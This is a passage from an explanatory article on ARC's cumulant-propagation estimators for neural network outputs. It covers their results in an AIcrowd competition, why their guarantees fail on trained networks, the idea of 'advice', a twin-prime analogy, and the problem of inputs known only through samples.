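Another team kept the third-order method and added a compressed fourth-order part, built from at most four patterns in how the covariances vary. jamesrahenry reports that this reduced the error at layer 32 by 77% compared with K = 3 and by 48% compared with K = 4, with about 1/200 of the computation that K = 4 needs. The error was still 7.94 times that of a sampling-type method with carefully spaced inputs. The same team found that error grew as depth to the power 2.69 at K = 3 and 4.13 at K = 4, fairly close to the conjectured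 3 and 4.

AIcrowd says the best Phase 1 methods tended to be variations of sampling. According to jamesrahenry, two entries had much better public scores than any published method could explain, but they disappeared from the leaderboard when AIcrowd rescored it. AIcrowd was still re-evaluating Phase 1 entries on private networks when it opened Phase 2.

The organizers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower so that cumulant methods would be more competitive. These networks have a depth-to-width ratio of 1/64, the same as the 4-layer, 256-wide networks where Wu and colleagues beat sampling by a factor of 10 to 100. If the conjectured (L/n)ᴷ scaling holds, cumulant methods should do much better than in Phase 1. Submissions close on 17 October 2026, and a participant wrote on AIcrowd's forum that the winners will be announced on 15 November.

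### Why the guarantees lapse after training

ARC says its methods are limited to random networks because they start from a Gaussian approximation and track the lowest-order deviations from it. In a trained network, particular higher-order deviations can become much more important.

A small example shows why raising K is not a good answer. Suppose 1,000 neurons each output +1 or −1, and training has made the product of six of them always equal +1, while any five of those six are independent. Then every cumulant of two to five different neurons from the group is zero and the cumulant of all six is 1, so a method that stops at order 4 or 5 misses the relationship.

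Tracking sixth-order cumulants in full would mean tracking about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ sets of six neurons. If the method is told which six neurons matter, which takes 51 bits to specify, it needs to track only one extra number.

Higher-order corrections can also make an estimate worse when a distribution is far from Gaussian. In the earlier example of a sum of 1,000 activations with a rare shared feature, the standard deviation is 104.8 and the kurtosis is about 82. The sum's average after a ReLU is 18, while the Gaussian estimate is 42. The fourth-order correction changes the estimate to −95, even though a ReLU's output is never negative. The expansion assumes small deviations from a Gaussian, and one shared feature is enough to violate that assumption. Conditioning on the feature avoids the problem.

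### Learned structure and a random remainder

Wu and colleagues propose treating the weights as a structured part, which training selected to give low loss, plus a random part. They compare this to the "structure versus randomness" dichotomy, which the mathematician Terence Tao has applied to prime numbers.

The simplest learned structure is the rank-one spike that one large training step adds to the random weights. At width 1,000, two vectors totaling 2,000 numbers describe the spike, while the full weight matrix has a million. Given those vectors, an estimator could condition on the shared direction and treat the rest of the weights as random.

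ARC calls such extra information "advice". The estimator would receive the advice along with the weights and use it to determine which higher-order deviations to track. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* explains that a random network needs no advice because it has no structure to point out. Each gradient step would update the advice as well as the weights. ARC compares this to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and the update as the inductive step. It has published an algorithm for the base case but not for the inductive step.

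The advice might be a new probability distribution over weights, chosen so that the trained weights look like a random draw from it. In the spike example, this distribution would be Gaussian with the spike as its mean. For a real network, it would have to capture everything training added to the weights that affects the estimate.

ARC calls its standard for success the matching sampling principle. For any architecture, there should be an estimator that, given the weights and a suitable explanation of their structure, is at least as accurate as sampling with the same computation. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC does not formally define but uses for methods that deduce the answer from the network's structure instead of generalizing from sampled outputs.

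The principle as stated so far allows an explanation that simply contains the answer. ARC prevents this by having the estimator answer a randomly chosen question about the network, so the explanation can't be tailored to that question in advance.

Wu and colleagues conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if it has access to the training history or whatever other process selected the parameters. They call this bold because it implies that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. They believe it because choosing deliberately what to check should never be worse than checking at random. But this doesn't show that making the choice takes little compute.

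### The comparison with primes

Twin primes, the pairs x and x + 2 that are both prime, show how accounting for a little structure can correct an estimate based on independence. Treating each integer x as prime independently with probability 1/ln x gives an estimate of about 6,247 pairs below one million, but there are actually 8,169.

The estimate ignores divisibility by small primes. Independence says that x and x + 2 are both odd with probability 1/4, but they are either both odd or both even, so the true probability is 1/2. The correction for 2 therefore doubles the estimate. For 3, independence gives a probability of (2/3)² = 4/9 that neither number is a multiple. The true probability is 1/3, because only one remainder in three works, so the estimate has to be multiplied by 3/4. The same argument gives a factor of

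(1 − 2/p)/(1 − 1/p)² = 1 − 1/(p − 1)²

for every odd prime p.

| Primes whose divisibility rules are included | Estimated twin primes below one million |
|---|---|
| None | 6,247 |
| 2 | 12,494 |
| 2 and 3 | 9,370 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 8,785 |
| 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 8,541 |
| All | 8,248 |

The final estimate is within 1% of the true count. For pairs x and x + 1, the correction factor for 2 is zero, which fixes the worst failure of the independence assumption. Nobody has proved that the formula stays accurate for ever larger numbers, or even that there are infinitely many twin primes, so an estimate of this kind can be very good long before a proof exists. ARC hopes to produce similarly good estimates for neural networks without waiting for proofs.

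In the table, including only the rule for 2 makes the estimate worse, moving it from 24% too low to 53% too high, even though the rule is correct. Henry similarly found that accurate corrections increased the error of a 32-layer calculation. An estimator given partial advice about a trained network could therefore be less accurate than one given none.

The comparison is weaker for finding the structure. The rules that matter for primes follow from the definition of a prime, and anyone can list them in order. Later rules matter less, and the rule for 101 changes the estimate by only 0.01%. Divisibility by one prime is also independent of divisibility by another over a full cycle of remainders, so the corrections multiply.

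A trained network comes with no such list. Its important features may depend on one another, and nobody knows whether their effects shrink quickly enough for the first few to suffice. Training produced these features, so they might be recoverable from the training history, but a list of gradient updates does not identify them the way the definition of a prime identifies divisors.

### What researchers have tried on trained networks

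Wu and colleagues used their estimator to train one small "student" network, of width 8, to reproduce the outputs of a random "teacher" network of width 16. Both had four hidden layers. They estimated the student's average error from the weights, without sampling inputs, and differentiated that estimate to train the student. The student learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary stochastic gradient descent for the same amount of computation. Wu and colleagues suggest that the estimates may get worse as the student's weights become less random. A width of 8 is also far from the wide limit, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of training from that of width.

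An earlier method using means and covariances had some success on real data. According to Wu and colleagues, *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* trained small networks on tasks such as MNIST by propagating separate statistics for each class. The class label is a simple kind of advice here, because it splits one complicated input distribution into several simpler ones.

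ARC researchers have also studied a network with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the output weights. They didn't expect ordinary cumulant propagation to work even here, because the output weights can make high-order cumulants the largest. They planned to expand the whole network in Hermite polynomials, store the coefficients as advice, and compute the output's cumulants from them. By late 2025 they could do the final sum by brute force if the hidden layer was vastly wider than the input, and they were looking for a faster method for less extreme widths. They had not yet compared the approach with sampling in experiments.

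No published work shows that advice makes these estimates beat sampling on a trained network, and ARC says that good methods are hard to design "even for tiny models".

Henry expects some of his findings to carry over to trained networks, though he has not measured this. He thinks errors will still accumulate and partly cancel, because this comes from chaining approximate steps and not from random weights. His repair would be harder to apply, since he fitted its coefficients on many networks with the same statistics. Random networks are easy to generate in any number, but it is unclear which other networks should count as similar to a given trained one.

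### The cost of finding structure

A short explanation can be very hard to find. In the example with six linked neurons, an estimator without advice would have far too many groups of neurons to test one by one. Training found the relationship, so there may be a way to find the explanation with less computation. ARC hopes to build up the explanation alongside the weights, using an amount of compute comparable to training.

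Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, separates this into two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour by training. He notes that mathematicians working by hand have discovered thousands of patterns and reliably explained them, but he puts the odds of the second bet at "less than 50-50".

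The history of mathematics may make patterns look easier to explain than they are, since people remember a pattern partly because someone explained it. The twin prime conjecture has had a convincing heuristic argument for about a century and still lacks a proof, though ARC needs only the heuristic argument. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' labour obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant probability of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

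One-way functions, such as the hash function SHA-256, cause a different problem. Suppose a network applies such a function to its own weights and behaves according to the result. The result might have a simple pattern, such as a long run of zeros, while the weights look completely random. No useful description of the weights as a draw from a structured distribution would reveal the pattern. ARC acknowledges this objection and says the advice may have to describe the function's output instead. An ordinary network is unlikely to compute a cryptographic function of its weights, but the example shows that compressing the weights does not always explain the behaviour.

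### Inputs known only through samples

Even with perfect advice about the weights, cumulant propagation would have to start from an input distribution with known cumulants, such as a standard Gaussian. We have no formula for the distribution of photographs or text, only examples. Wu and colleagues list this as a key open challenge, and Christiano counts real-world data as a separate requirement for success.

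Estimating the input cumulants from examples would introduce sampling error that spreads through the whole calculation. With 1,000 examples of 1,000 independent coordinates, the estimated correlations have a typical size of 1/√1,000, or 0.032, although the true ones are zero. Random weights create real correlations of the same size in a network of width 1,000, so the estimator would begin with as much noise as signal. Higher cumulants are more numerous and usually noisier. For rare events, the examples may not include the relevant inputs at all.

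Another option is to train a generative model that turns Gaussian noise into realistic inputs, then treat the generator and the original network as one larger network whose inputs are exactly Gaussian. But the generator is also trained, so the estimator needs advice about its structure too. And the result describes generated inputs, which may differ most from real ones in the rare cases that matter.
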